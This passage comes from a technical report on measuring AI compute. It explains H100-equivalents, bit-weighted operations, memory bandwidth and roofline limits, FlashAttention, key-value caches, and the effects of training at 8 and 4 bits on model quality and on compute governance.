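People who would correct the count choose one weighting and apply it to every chip. The most common version is the H100-equivalent, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database calculates as

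H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak speed of one chip ÷ peak speed of one H100).

Both speeds are for 8-bit numbers and exclude the doubling that NVIDIA advertises for matrices with many zeros. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. (Effective compute corrects for better algorithms instead, and applies to training totals.)

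Dividing a supercomputer's speed by a chip's speed gives the equivalent number of chips only if both speeds are for the same number format. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) uses 16-bit speeds and projects that the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will reach 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s. Dividing by the H100's 16-bit speed gives about 20 million H100s, whereas using its 8-bit speed would wrongly give 10 million.

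Weighting each operation by the number of bits in its format removes the need to match formats when comparing counts. A 16-bit operation then counts for twice as much as an 8-bit one. An H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit or 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and both come to about 15,800 trillion bit-operations per second. Epoch AI uses this unit to track value for money. It estimates that an inflation-adjusted dollar spent on AI chips bought about 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second in early 2023 and about 1.4 × 10^12 by the end of 2025. US export rules use a similar formula.

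Weighting operations by their number of bits works when halving the bits doubles the speed, which is usual but not universal. Epoch AI says an H100 is 59 times as fast with 8-bit integers as with 32-bit numbers processed outside its tensor cores. That figure seems to include the advertised doubling for sparse matrices; without it, the ratio is nearer 30. Weighting by bits accounts for only a factor of 4 of this difference.

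Bit-weighting also assumes that an operation with half the bits is worth half as much. A B200 can do 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which is equal to about 2.3 H100s under bit-weighting. But the H100 has no 4-bit mode, so a developer whose model works just as well with 4-bit numbers would need about 4.5 H100s, running at 8 bits, to match the B200's arithmetic. A developer whose model needs 8 bits would need only 2.3, if the B200 follows the usual pattern and runs half as fast at 8 bits as at 4.

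### The same chip, several numbers of H100s

The count changes again if the comparison uses memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic speed. The clearest case is the H200, which has the same logic as the H100 but more memory of a newer type, according to IFP, a US think tank. It therefore counts as exactly one H100 by arithmetic speed. Its memory bandwidth is 4.8 trillion bytes per second, against 3.35 trillion for the H100, so it counts as 1.43 H100s by bandwidth. The table makes the same comparison for two other chips, using SemiAnalysis' specifications and the same assumption about the B200's 8-bit speed.

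| One chip, counted in H100s | By 8-bit arithmetic | By memory bandwidth | By memory size |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 1.00 | 1.43 | 1.76 |
| MI300X | 1.32 | 1.58 | 2.40 |
| B200 | 2.27 | 2.39 | 2.25 |

Replacing 10,000 H100s with 10,000 H200s would add no computing power by Epoch AI's measure, but the new chips could read data from memory 43 per cent faster. For the B200, it makes little difference whether one measures operations or memory speed.

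None of these columns predicts the price. The MI300X beats the H100 on all three measures, yet SemiAnalysis lists it at $1.16 an hour and the H100 at $1.55. Customers may be paying for something the specifications leave out, such as software that works better with NVIDIA's chips.

For the world's total stock of chips, differences like those for the H200 may not matter much. The 90 per cent confidence intervals for Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales typically span a factor of about two, which is wider than the gap between 1.00 and 1.43. Tests of chips running AI models can show much larger gaps. SemiAnalysis compared the H100 with the GB300, a newer relative of the B200, on the language model Qwen 3.5. With each user receiving 108 tokens per second, the GB300 produced 53,073 tokens per second per chip, almost 13 times the H100's 4,154.

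That ratio applies to one model at one speed, so it shouldn't become the new conversion rate. The GB300s were also in racks that connect 72 chips, which helps when a model is too large for a single chip. An H100 might compare better on a smaller model or with users willing to wait.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates how much demand the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could serve. To make this conversion, Epoch AI had to choose a model (Kimi K2.6), a minimum speed of 35 tokens per second for each user, and three kinds of request. The shortest had 8,000 tokens of input and the longest had 128,000, each with 1,000 tokens of output. Different choices would have given a different capacity for the same chips.

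The main objection to correcting the count is that a figure in H100-equivalents looks neutral but gives only the number of H100s that would match a set of chips at 8-bit arithmetic when nothing else slows them down. Epoch AI calls it "an imperfect proxy" but still considers operations per second the most useful single measure. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported in its *Data Insights* series that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The 8-bit figure alone would therefore have missed much of the growth in capacity to run agents.

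*No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, compares two imaginary countries that each own 2 million H100-equivalents. One has about 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the newest, packed into a few data centres with fast connections. The other has about 7 million chips, most of them old or weak. ChinaTalk argues that only the first country could train the next generation of leading models, because the second would lose too much time moving data within and between its chips. The article was a reply to Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, who had asked why China couldn't simply connect four or ten times as many chips. The example doesn't measure how much time the second country would lose, and ChinaTalk concludes that FLOP/s is perhaps the best measure for now.

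### What would settle the disagreement

Whether to correct the count or replace it depends partly on how similar future chips will be. If arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth rise together, as they did between the H100 and the B200, one conversion rate will work for many jobs. If more chips resemble the H200, or abandon the GPU's design, it will work for fewer. The choice also depends on how often chips wait for memory in practice and how much worse models become when developers use fewer bits. Hooker's case for replacement depends instead on how much abilities vary among models with equal training compute. If those abilities vary widely, even a perfect conversion between chips would not help a regulator.

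## Memory reads and writes

The time an accelerator spends waiting for memory depends heavily on the job. An H100 can reach around 40 per cent of its peak speed when training a language model, but less than 1 per cent when generating an answer for a single user.

### Where a chip keeps its numbers

A chip has several kinds of memory, and the faster kinds are smaller. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) describes the memory of NVIDIA's A100, the H100's predecessor. The A100's main memory, known as high-bandwidth memory, holds 40 or 80 gigabytes and can move 1.5 to 2 trillion bytes per second. Each of the chip's 108 cores also has 192 kilobytes of on-chip memory. Together these hold only about 21 megabytes, but they can move an estimated 19 trillion bytes per second, roughly ten times as much as the main memory.

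A language model with billions of parameters doesn't fit in 21 megabytes, so the chip has to fetch the parameters from main memory every time it runs the model. Whether fetching them slows the chip down depends on how much arithmetic it does with each number.

### The roofline model

Williams, Waterman and Patterson, in *Roofline* (2009), put this into a formula:

attainable speed = the lesser of (peak FLOP/s) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity).

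Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves to or from main memory. Multiplying it by the memory bandwidth, in bytes per second, gives the maximum speed the memory allows, in operations per second. On a graph, attainable speed rises with intensity until it reaches the chip's peak and then stays flat, like the outline of a roof. The intensity at the corner, called the ridge point, equals the peak speed divided by the bandwidth. A program is memory-bound if its intensity is below the ridge point and compute-bound if it is above.

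For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, the ridge point is 989 trillion operations per second divided by 3.35 trillion bytes per second, or about 295 operations per byte. Few simple programs come close to that ratio. To add two long lists of 16-bit numbers, the chip reads four bytes and writes two for every addition, so the intensity is one sixth of an operation per byte. At that intensity, the H100 can perform at most 0.56 trillion operations per second, less than a thousandth of its peak.

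Williams and his co-authors compared two AMD processors, the Opteron X2 and its successor, the X4. The X4 had slightly more than four times the peak speed but the same memory bandwidth, so the ridge point rose from 1.0 to 4.4 operations per byte. A program with an intensity of 1 or less gained nothing from the higher peak speed. One of their test programs, which multiplies a matrix of mostly zeros by a list of numbers, had an intensity of at most 0.25, so the two processors were close to interchangeable for that program despite the difference in FLOP/s.

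The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes that the chip fetches the next numbers while it works on the current ones and never waits for anything else.

### One token for one user

Take a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits (one byte) each, on a single H100. The model takes up 70 of the chip's 80 gigabytes. To produce one token for one user, the chip reads every parameter once and does two operations with it:

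- arithmetic: 140 billion operations ÷ 1,979 trillion per second ≈ 0.07 milliseconds
- memory: 70 billion bytes ÷ 3.35 trillion per second ≈ 21 milliseconds

The chip can read memory and do arithmetic at the same time, so the token takes only as long as the memory reads, about 21 milliseconds, and the user gets at most 48 tokens per second. The arithmetic units are idle for 99.7 per cent of that time, so a chip with twice the arithmetic speed and the same memory would be no faster. An H200 counts as one H100 by arithmetic speed, but its higher memory bandwidth would cut the time to 14.6 milliseconds.

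Measurements show the same effect. In *AI and Memory Wall* (2024), Gholami, Yao and colleagues timed two older language models, BERT-Base and GPT-2, on an Intel processor. The models are about the same size and needed about the same number of operations, but GPT-2 took much longer at every text length they tested. BERT-Base processes a whole passage at once, while GPT-2 generates text one token at a time and has to read its parameters again for each token.

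### Many users at once

A company that serves many users can batch their requests, which means reading each parameter once and applying it to all of them. With 100 users, the H100 in the example still reads 70 gigabytes per step but does 14 trillion operations, which take 7 milliseconds. The step still takes 21 milliseconds but produces 100 tokens instead of one. At about 295 users, the arithmetic takes as long as the memory reads. This threshold would be the same with 16-bit numbers, because the chip would read twice as many bytes and do arithmetic half as fast.

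A chip can process a prompt's tokens together, much as it processes a batch of requests, because it has them all from the start. It can't do this when generating an answer, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

The blog post *How fast can an LLM go?* calculates how fast a model of nearly the same size can run on two H100s, also at 8 bits. Reading a prompt of 1,024 tokens takes at least 37 milliseconds. By the same method, writing an answer of 1,024 tokens for a single user takes at least 10.6 seconds, about 290 times as long for roughly the same number of operations. Writing answers for 64 users at once takes 13.1 seconds, only 23 per cent longer than for one. That is about 0.2 seconds of chip time per answer, less than six times as much as for a prompt of the same length.

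The idle arithmetic units can also process new prompts while the chips generate answers for other users. In the post's example, all 64 prompts fit into this spare capacity, so in theory half of the operations take no extra time. In the post's comparison with published benchmarks, most real systems reach 20 to 50 per cent of its theoretical limits.

### The stored context

Batching has a limit, because each user's conversation needs memory of its own. For every token in a conversation, a transformer calculates lists of numbers, its keys and values, which later tokens use in attention. Chips store these in a key-value cache to avoid calculating them again for every new token. The size of the cache is

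2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number.

A head is one of several copies of the attention mechanism that run side by side. The factor of 2 is there because the cache holds both keys and values. The model in the blog post has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and 128 numbers per head, so at 8 bits each token takes 164 kilobytes, and a conversation of 1,536 tokens takes 252 megabytes. The single H100 in the earlier example has 10 gigabytes left after loading the model, which is enough for 39 such conversations, but it would need 295 to keep its arithmetic units busy.

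Adding chips makes room for more users' caches, but the chips still have to read each cache separately at every step. At 1,536 tokens, one H100 needs about 75 microseconds to read a user's cache and about 73 microseconds to do that user's arithmetic. Each extra user therefore adds more reading time than arithmetic time, so reading takes longer overall no matter how many users share the parameters. The same is true for any conversation longer than about 1,500 tokens. At 131,072 tokens, reading the cache takes 6.4 milliseconds per user, and the arithmetic takes 0.24 milliseconds.

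Developers have redesigned attention to shrink the cache. In earlier models such as GPT-3, every attention head had its own keys and values. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) calculates that at 131,072 tokens and 16 bits, GPT-3's cache would take up 618 gigabytes, more than its 350 gigabytes of parameters. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama models, groups of heads share keys and values, which reduces the cache to 43 gigabytes. The Chinese developer DeepSeek compresses keys and values together, which makes its cache about a tenth as large as it would be with separate keys and values for every head. Patel and Singh argue that developers made these changes mainly to suit the hardware. Sharing keys and values doesn't change the arithmetic of comparing tokens, so an operation count would miss most of the benefit.

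### FlashAttention

FlashAttention is a clear example of a program that became faster by doing more operations. Attention compares the tokens in a passage and produces a square grid of scores. A function called softmax then turns each row into weights that add up to one, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials in the row. Standard software writes the grid to main memory, reads it back to calculate the weights, writes the weights, and reads them again for the last step. A passage of 1,024 tokens has about a million scores for each head in each layer.

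Dao and his colleagues split the grid into blocks small enough for the fast on-chip memory, so the chip never has to write the whole grid to main memory. The difficulty is that softmax needs the sum of the whole row, while the chip sees only one block at a time. FlashAttention therefore keeps two numbers for each row, the largest score so far, m, and the sum of the exponentials measured relative to it, ℓ. To combine two blocks, it calculates

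m = max(m₁, m₂) and ℓ = e^(m₁ − m) × ℓ₁ + e^(m₂ − m) × ℓ₂,

and rescales the partial result to match. The answer is the same as with the standard method, apart from rounding. During the backward pass, FlashAttention calculates the scores again instead of fetching them from memory, which is where the extra operations come from. The researchers compared the two methods on an A100, using the attention layer of a medium-sized GPT-2 model:

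| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Operations (billions) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Main-memory reads and writes (gigabytes) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

Compared with standard attention, FlashAttention did 13 per cent more operations, moved about a ninth as many bytes and was 5.7 times as fast. The paper's operation counts look too low for its settings, since the two matrix multiplications of the forward pass alone should take about 275 billion operations. Whatever the exact totals, FlashAttention does more arithmetic, because it needs seven large matrix multiplications across the forward and backward passes and standard attention needs six.

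The times roughly fit the roofline model. At 1.5 to 2 trillion bytes per second, moving 40.3 gigabytes takes 20 to 27 milliseconds, so memory traffic accounts for at least half of the standard method's time. For FlashAttention, the traffic takes 2 to 3 milliseconds, and its seven multiplications would take about 3 milliseconds at the 312 trillion FLOP/s that NVIDIA lists for the A100. Arithmetic and memory traffic therefore take similar amounts of time, and other delays make up much of the rest.

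Researchers had previously tried to speed up attention by approximating it with fewer operations. Dao and colleagues point out that many of these methods were no faster in practice because they did not reduce memory traffic. FlashAttention saves more traffic to main memory on chips with larger on-chip memory.

Later versions adapt the method to newer chips. FlashAttention-2 divides the work better between a chip's cores, according to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, such as the B200, that reached 1,613 trillion FLOP/s, or 71 per cent of the peak.

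On Blackwell, main memory is no longer the biggest bottleneck. The tensor cores are twice as fast as in the previous generation, but the units that calculate exponentials have barely improved. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026) reports that, for a block of 256 by 128 scores, the matrix multiplications and the exponentials each take 2,048 clock cycles. The matrix multiplications involve about 16.8 million operations, while there are only 32,768 exponentials, so each exponential takes as long as 512 ordinary operations. Counting an exponential as 8 operations, as the Netlib slide does for a logarithm, would greatly understate this time. FlashAttention-4 avoids the slow units by approximating exponentials with additions and multiplications, so it again saves time by doing more arithmetic.

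### The energy cost of fetching a number

Moving data also uses energy. Patel and Singh, relying on older estimates by the engineer Mark Horowitz, put the energy needed to fetch 64 bits from a separate memory chip at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). A floating-point operation on the processor uses a few picojoules, so one fetch uses as much energy as several hundred operations.

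These figures are for chips with 45-nanometre circuits, a much older technology, and they can't be right for an H100. At full bandwidth, an H100 fetches about 420 billion groups of 64 bits per second, which would take 540 to 1,090 watts at the old energy per fetch. NVIDIA lists a maximum of 700 watts for the whole chip. The old energy figure for arithmetic is also too high, since 989 trillion operations per second at even 2 picojoules each would take nearly 2,000 watts. Fetches and arithmetic both take less energy now, but we can't work out how much they still differ from the H100's power limit alone.

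If the ratio is still anywhere near as large, the energy used per operation depends on batch size. When the 70-billion-parameter model serves one user, the chip does 16 operations for every 64 bits of parameters it fetches, and fetching uses most of the energy. When the model serves 295 users at once, the chip does 4,720 operations for every 64 bits, and arithmetic uses most of the energy. An estimate of electricity use based only on operation counts would therefore need to assume a typical batch size.

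### Arithmetic has grown faster than bandwidth

Gholami and his colleagues found that the peak arithmetic speed of server hardware tripled every two years for 20 years, while memory bandwidth grew 1.6-fold every two years. Over that period, arithmetic speed rose about 60,000-fold and bandwidth about 100-fold. Engineers call this trend the "memory wall".

Part of the increase in arithmetic speed comes from using shorter numbers. Gholami and colleagues credit the switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers with more than a tenfold gain in speed. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) compared AI chips at a fixed 32 bits and found that arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years and memory bandwidth about every four. Over 20 years, those rates would multiply speed by about 400 and bandwidth by about 30, widening the gap by a factor of about 13 instead of 600.

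Recent NVIDIA chips don't all follow the trend. The table gives their ridge points in operations per byte. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the B200's 16-bit speed as 2,250 trillion FLOP/s. The B200's 8-bit speed is again half its 4-bit speed. The figures for Rubin, the generation that followed in 2026, come from NVIDIA.

| Chip | Bandwidth (trillion bytes per second) | Ridge point, 16-bit | Ridge point, 8-bit |
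|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2.0 | 156 | 312 |
| H100 | 3.35 | 295 | 591 |
| H200 | 4.8 | 206 | 412 |
| B200 | 8.0 | 281 | 563 |
| Rubin | 19.2 | 208 | 911 |

The ridge point nearly doubled between the A100 and the H100. At 16 bits it has since fallen, because memory bandwidth has grown faster than arithmetic speed. At 8 bits it jumped with Rubin, because NVIDIA made Rubin 4.4 times as fast at 8 bits as at 16, instead of the usual two times. A Rubin chip has to process about 456 tokens at once to keep its 8-bit arithmetic units busy, compared with 281 for a B200. Whether arithmetic speed is still growing faster than memory bandwidth therefore depends on whether developers use 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic.

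Bandwidth figures can also change before a chip reaches customers. When NVIDIA launched Rubin in January 2026, Tom's Hardware reported a bandwidth of 22 trillion bytes per second. NVIDIA now lists 19.2 trillion, about 13 per cent less. The listed 4-bit training speed is still 35,000 trillion FLOP/s, so someone who tracked only FLOP/s would have missed the change.

### Is training different?

FLOP may still be a defensible measure of training, because large training runs are mostly compute-bound. During training, a chip processes whole passages at once, as it does with a prompt. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B mostly on sequences of 8,192 tokens, far more than the 295 an H100 needs to be compute-bound. Utilisation was 38 to 43 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent in the example with one user.

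Epoch AI's 2023 study put typical utilisation in training at 20 to 70 per cent, so the number of operations alone is enough to estimate chip time to within a factor of 3.5. Chip time for inference is much harder to predict from the number of operations. One token from the 70-billion-parameter model takes 21 milliseconds of an H100's time when the chip serves one user, but only 0.2 milliseconds when it serves 100 short conversations at once.

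Memory affects training too. With FlashAttention, Dao and colleagues trained GPT-2 three times as fast as with other common software, although the chips did slightly more operations. For BERT-large, they were only 15 per cent faster than the record in an industry speed contest. The record-holding software was already well tuned, and the passages were half as long as GPT-2's, which makes attention a smaller part of the work. The 15 per cent is probably a better guide to how much time a careful developer loses to memory traffic.

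When arithmetic gets faster, waiting for memory takes up a larger share of a training run. Suppose chips spend 80 hours of a 100-hour run on arithmetic and 20 waiting for memory. On chips with four times the arithmetic speed and the same memory bandwidth, the run would take 40 hours, half of it waiting. Training with fewer bits per number also adds memory traffic, because chips have to convert numbers to the shorter format. *FLAMIA* (2026), a paper on training attention with 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, explains that the usual method makes two converted copies of each of six matrices. Making these copies can take up a substantial share of the time spent on attention.

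Developers who are short of memory can also recompute intermediate results instead of storing them. Gholami and colleagues report that this can cut the memory needed for those results to as little as a fifth, while adding about 20 per cent more computation.

Some kinds of training also require the model to generate text. In reinforcement learning, a language model generates many answers, and a training program adjusts the model according to how good they are. The chips produce these answers one token at a time, just as they do for users. They can work on large batches, but if the answers run to thousands of tokens, the key-value cache slows them down in the same way. As a developer does more of its training this way, its operation count becomes a worse guide to the chip time it needed.

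In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose an international system for pausing large training runs. They acknowledge that memory traffic and arithmetic intensity affect how much of a chip's speed a developer can use. They still prefer FLOP as the trigger for a pause, because measures of memory are complex and vary too much to make a clear rule. This is reasonable for a limit on the number of operations in a training run, because time spent waiting for memory doesn't change that number.

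The argument is weaker for limits on hardware. Al Ramiah and colleagues also mention proposals to limit the speed of a whole chip cluster, such as to 10^20 FLOP/s, which is about 100,000 H100s at 16 bits. Such a limit would treat H100s and H200s alike, although H200s can generate answers faster. Some export rules also cover memory bandwidth.

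## Bit precision

A chip can move and multiply more numbers per second if each number takes up fewer bits. A FLOP count doesn't record how many bits each number used, so a 32-bit multiplication and a 4-bit one each add one to the total.

### How a chip stores a number

A floating-point number has three parts, much like a number in scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, some bits hold an exponent, which sets the number's rough size, and the rest hold a fraction, which supplies its digits. In most cases

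value = ± 2^(exponent − offset) × (1 + fraction),

where the offset is a constant that makes negative powers possible. The usual 4-bit format has two exponent bits, one fraction bit and an offset of 1. An exponent of 3 and a fraction of one half give 2² × 1.5 = 6, the largest value. Apart from the sign, the only values are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. (An exponent of 0 follows a slightly different rule, so that the format can include zero.)

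| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | Gap between 1 and the next value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 0.0000001 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.001 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 0.008 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.125 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 |

A number format's exponent bits determine its range, and its fraction bits determine its precision. BF16 has more exponent bits and fewer fraction bits than FP16, the other 16-bit format. During training, a model's gradients, the numbers that show how to adjust each parameter, often fall outside FP16's range. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains that developers who use FP16 therefore multiply the loss by a number such as 1,024 and divide the gradients by it afterwards. BF16 has the same range as FP32, so developers can skip this step, and most now prefer BF16 for training.

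BF16 trades precision for range. Adding 0.003 to 1 in BF16 gives 1, because the next value it can represent is about 1.008. Many small adjustments to a parameter would be lost to rounding, so developers keep a master copy of the parameters in 32 bits.

With 4 bits, the range is so small that groups of numbers have to share a scale. NVIDIA describes its version, NVFP4, in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). Each block of 16 numbers has an 8-bit scale that maps the largest to 6. If the largest is 0.12, the scale is 0.02 and the block can hold 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.12. A value of 0.045 becomes 0.04, and anything below 0.005 becomes zero. If the largest is 1.2, everything below 0.05 becomes zero, so one outlier can turn the rest of its block into zeros. The shared scale adds half a bit per number, so a "4-bit" number takes up 4.5 bits.

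### Peak speed by precision

Circuits for shorter numbers take up less space, so designers can fit more of them on a chip. Epoch AI lists the H100's tensor cores at about 495 trillion FLOP/s for TF32, NVIDIA's substitute for 32-bit numbers. Peak speed doubles at 16 bits and doubles again at 8 bits. Halving the bits also halves memory traffic, because each number takes up half as many bytes.

Doubling a chip's speed when the number of bits is halved is a design choice, and NVIDIA doesn't always make it. The GB200 handles 4-bit numbers twice as fast as 8-bit ones, but the GB300 handles them three times as fast. Both are Blackwell chips, which handle 6-bit numbers no faster than 8-bit ones. The names of number formats can also mislead, since TF32 keeps only 19 bits of each number.

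Suppose a developer needs 10^25 operations and has 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent utilisation:

- 16-bit: 10^25 ÷ (10,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days
- 8-bit: 10^25 ÷ (10,000 × 1,979 trillion × 0.4) ≈ 1.3 million seconds, or 15 days

The FLOP count is 10^25 in both cases, but the 8-bit run takes about 3.5 million GPU-hours and the 16-bit run about 7 million.

This assumes that utilisation stays the same, which is optimistic, because only some of the work speeds up and converting numbers between formats takes time. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports that training a model with 4 billion parameters was only about 20 per cent faster with NVFP4 than with BF16, although Blackwell's peak throughput is four or six times as high with 4-bit numbers. If the multiplications moved to 4-bit ran four times as fast and nothing else changed, they took up only about 22 per cent of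 the BF16 training time.

NVIDIA also advertises a peak speed for matrices in which two of every four values are zero, which can double the figure again without any change of format. The chip stores only the other two values and their positions, picks out the matching inputs and does half the multiplications, but NVIDIA counts the skipped ones too. A developer who trains an ordinary model, without forcing half the values to zero, gets no speedup from this feature.

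For the H100, the doubled 16-bit figure and the ordinary 8-bit figure are both 1,979 trillion, so a reader can't tell from the number alone which is meant. The doubled 8-bit figure is 3,958 trillion. Someone who used it to estimate the total operations in the 29-day run from the number of chips and hours would get 4 × 10^25 instead of 10^25.

### Fewer bits as fewer parameters

An 8-bit run that finishes in half the time may produce a worse model. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024) reports how much worse, based on 465 language models, most of which had between 30 and 220 million parameters and were trained on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens. The researchers varied the precision from 3 to 12 bits separately for the parameters, the activations (the intermediate results passed between layers) and the keys and values used in attention, and trained 16-bit models for comparison.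 They rounded to integers, and only in the forward pass.

Lower precision raised the loss in the same way as removing parameters. When all three parts use P bits,

effective parameters = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³,

where γ is a constant that measures how sensitive the model is to rounding. The cube is there because the model suffers from three kinds of rounding. Kumar and colleagues put this number in place of N in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to predict the loss.

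"Scaling Laws for Precision" measures training compute as (6/16) × N × D × P, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and P is the precision in bits. This is the usual 6ND count multiplied by P/16. For a given amount of compute and number of tokens, the best precision maximizes (1 − e^(−P/γ))³ ÷ P, where γ is a fitted constant. This expression doesn't depend on N or D, so the best precision is the same for every compute budget. The paper's fits put it at 7 to 8 bits.

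The table shows three runs with the same text and bit-weighted cost. It assumes γ = 4 for illustration, which makes 7.6 bits the best precision. Parameter and operation counts are relative to the 16-bit run.

| Bits | Parameters | Operations | Effective parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.01 |

The 8-bit model is the best of the three, although all three cost the same. Models trained with the same number of operations can also differ in quality. If all three models had the same number of parameters, their effective parameter counts would be 0.95, 0.65 and 0.25.

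Kumar and colleagues also studied models trained in 16 bits and then rounded to lower precision to make them cheaper to run. Rounding did more damage to models trained on more text, perhaps because each parameter stored more information. Beyond a certain point, additional training operations made the rounded model worse.

Kumar and colleagues based their numerical estimates on small models, before large-scale 4-bit training, and tested their predictions on models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. They suggested that the move to fewer bits might have to stop at about 4. When they tried floating-point formats, the best precision was again near 7 or 8 bits, but the 4-bit models did better than the integer-based formula predicted.

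Later theory helps explain why. Integers are evenly spaced, so rounding errors can be large relative to small values. Floating-point steps shrink along with the numbers, which keeps the error roughly proportional to the value. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) shows that, in a simplified model, both kinds of rounding reduce the effective amount of data, but only integer-style rounding also reduces the effective number of parameters.

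*Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) treats exponent and fraction bits separately, but still expresses the damage from quantization as a loss of parameters that grows with the amount of training data. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) also uses effective parameters and assumes that each extra bit helps less than the one before. Researchers still use the 2024 idea of effective parameters, but they disagree on how to convert bits into parameters.

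### Training with 8 bits

DeepSeek did most of the matrix multiplication for its V3 model with 8-bit numbers. It first compared 8-bit and 16-bit training on two other models, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports a difference in loss below 0.25 per cent. Those models had 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), so both were far larger than any model Kumar and colleagues trained.

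The result depended on DeepSeek's software as well as the number of bits. To multiply matrices, a chip adds up long lists of products. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) notes that NVIDIA's 8-bit tensor cores kept only 14 bits of the running total. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports that DeepSeek moved the partial sums into 32-bit storage at regular intervals and gave each group of 128 numbers its own scale. Two developers can therefore do the same number of 8-bit operations on the same chips and get sums of different accuracy. *To FP8 and Back Again* argues that DeepSeek would not have needed special programs if earlier 8-bit methods had been stable enough, and that researchers should test new methods rigorously before calling them equivalent to 16-bit training.

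### Training with 4 bits

With only eight magnitudes available, rounding needs more care. Suppose a gradient is 0.2 and the nearest values are 0 and 0.5. Ordinary rounding always gives 0, so the training program never makes that adjustment. NVIDIA's method rounds gradients at random. It would round this one up to 0.5 with a probability of 40 per cent and down to 0 otherwise, which gives 0.2 on average.

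NVIDIA also spreads out outliers before rounding, using a Hadamard transform that replaces each group of 16 numbers with scaled sums and differences of all of them. If one number is 16 and the others are zero, the transform turns them into sixteen values of 4 or −4, which suit a shared scale much better. The chip applies the same transform to both matrices before it multiplies them, so the effects cancel out.

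In 2025, NVIDIA used these methods to train a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens and compared it with an 8-bit version. The 4-bit model's loss was less than 1 per cent higher than the 8-bit model's for most of the run and just over 1.5 per cent higher near the end. It scored 62.58 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, compared with 62.62 for the 8-bit model. It did worse on coding tests, averaging 56.7 per cent against 59.5, although NVIDIA suspects the difference was noise.

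Developers have since trained much larger models this way. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for each token. NVIDIA trained the model on 25 trillion tokens and switched a copy to 8 bits after 19 trillion. The copy's loss improved, but its test scores did not.

NVIDIA copied the larger model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) at three points during its 4-bit training and trained each copy in 16 bits for another 74 billion tokens. On average, the 4-bit model's loss was less than 0.4 per cent higher than the copies'. But the copies had already trained on trillions of tokens in 4 bits, so the comparison doesn't show how well a model would do if it used 16 bits from the start.

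Other experiments trained a separate 16-bit model for comparison. *Full-Stack FP4* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model whose training also used 4 bits for attention and for the optimiser, the part of the training program that updates the parameters. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues combined several methods and tested them on models with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters. The table lists these results beside NVIDIA's.

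| Parameters | Training tokens | Compared with | Extra loss with 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 64 billion | 16-bit model | 0.84% |
| 8 billion | 1 trillion | 16-bit model | under 1.2% |
| 30 billion (3 billion active) | 1 trillion | 16-bit model | under 0.81% |
| 12 billion | 10 trillion | 8-bit model | just over 1.5% |
| 550 billion (55 billion active) | 20 trillion | 16-bit copies | under 0.4% |

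*UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar result for another 8-billion-parameter model, whose loss was 1.1 per cent higher in 4 bits (2.290) than in 16 bits (2.265).

The gap may narrow in larger projects. In *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining* (2026), it shrank but did not disappear as training compute grew, though the models had at most 324 million parameters. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of 4-bit methods didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, so short experiments can favour the wrong method. Much of the evidence for 4-bit training also comes from NVIDIA, which sells the chips that benefit from it. Still, the results make Kumar and colleagues' doubts about 4 bits look too pessimistic.

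### Several formats in one run

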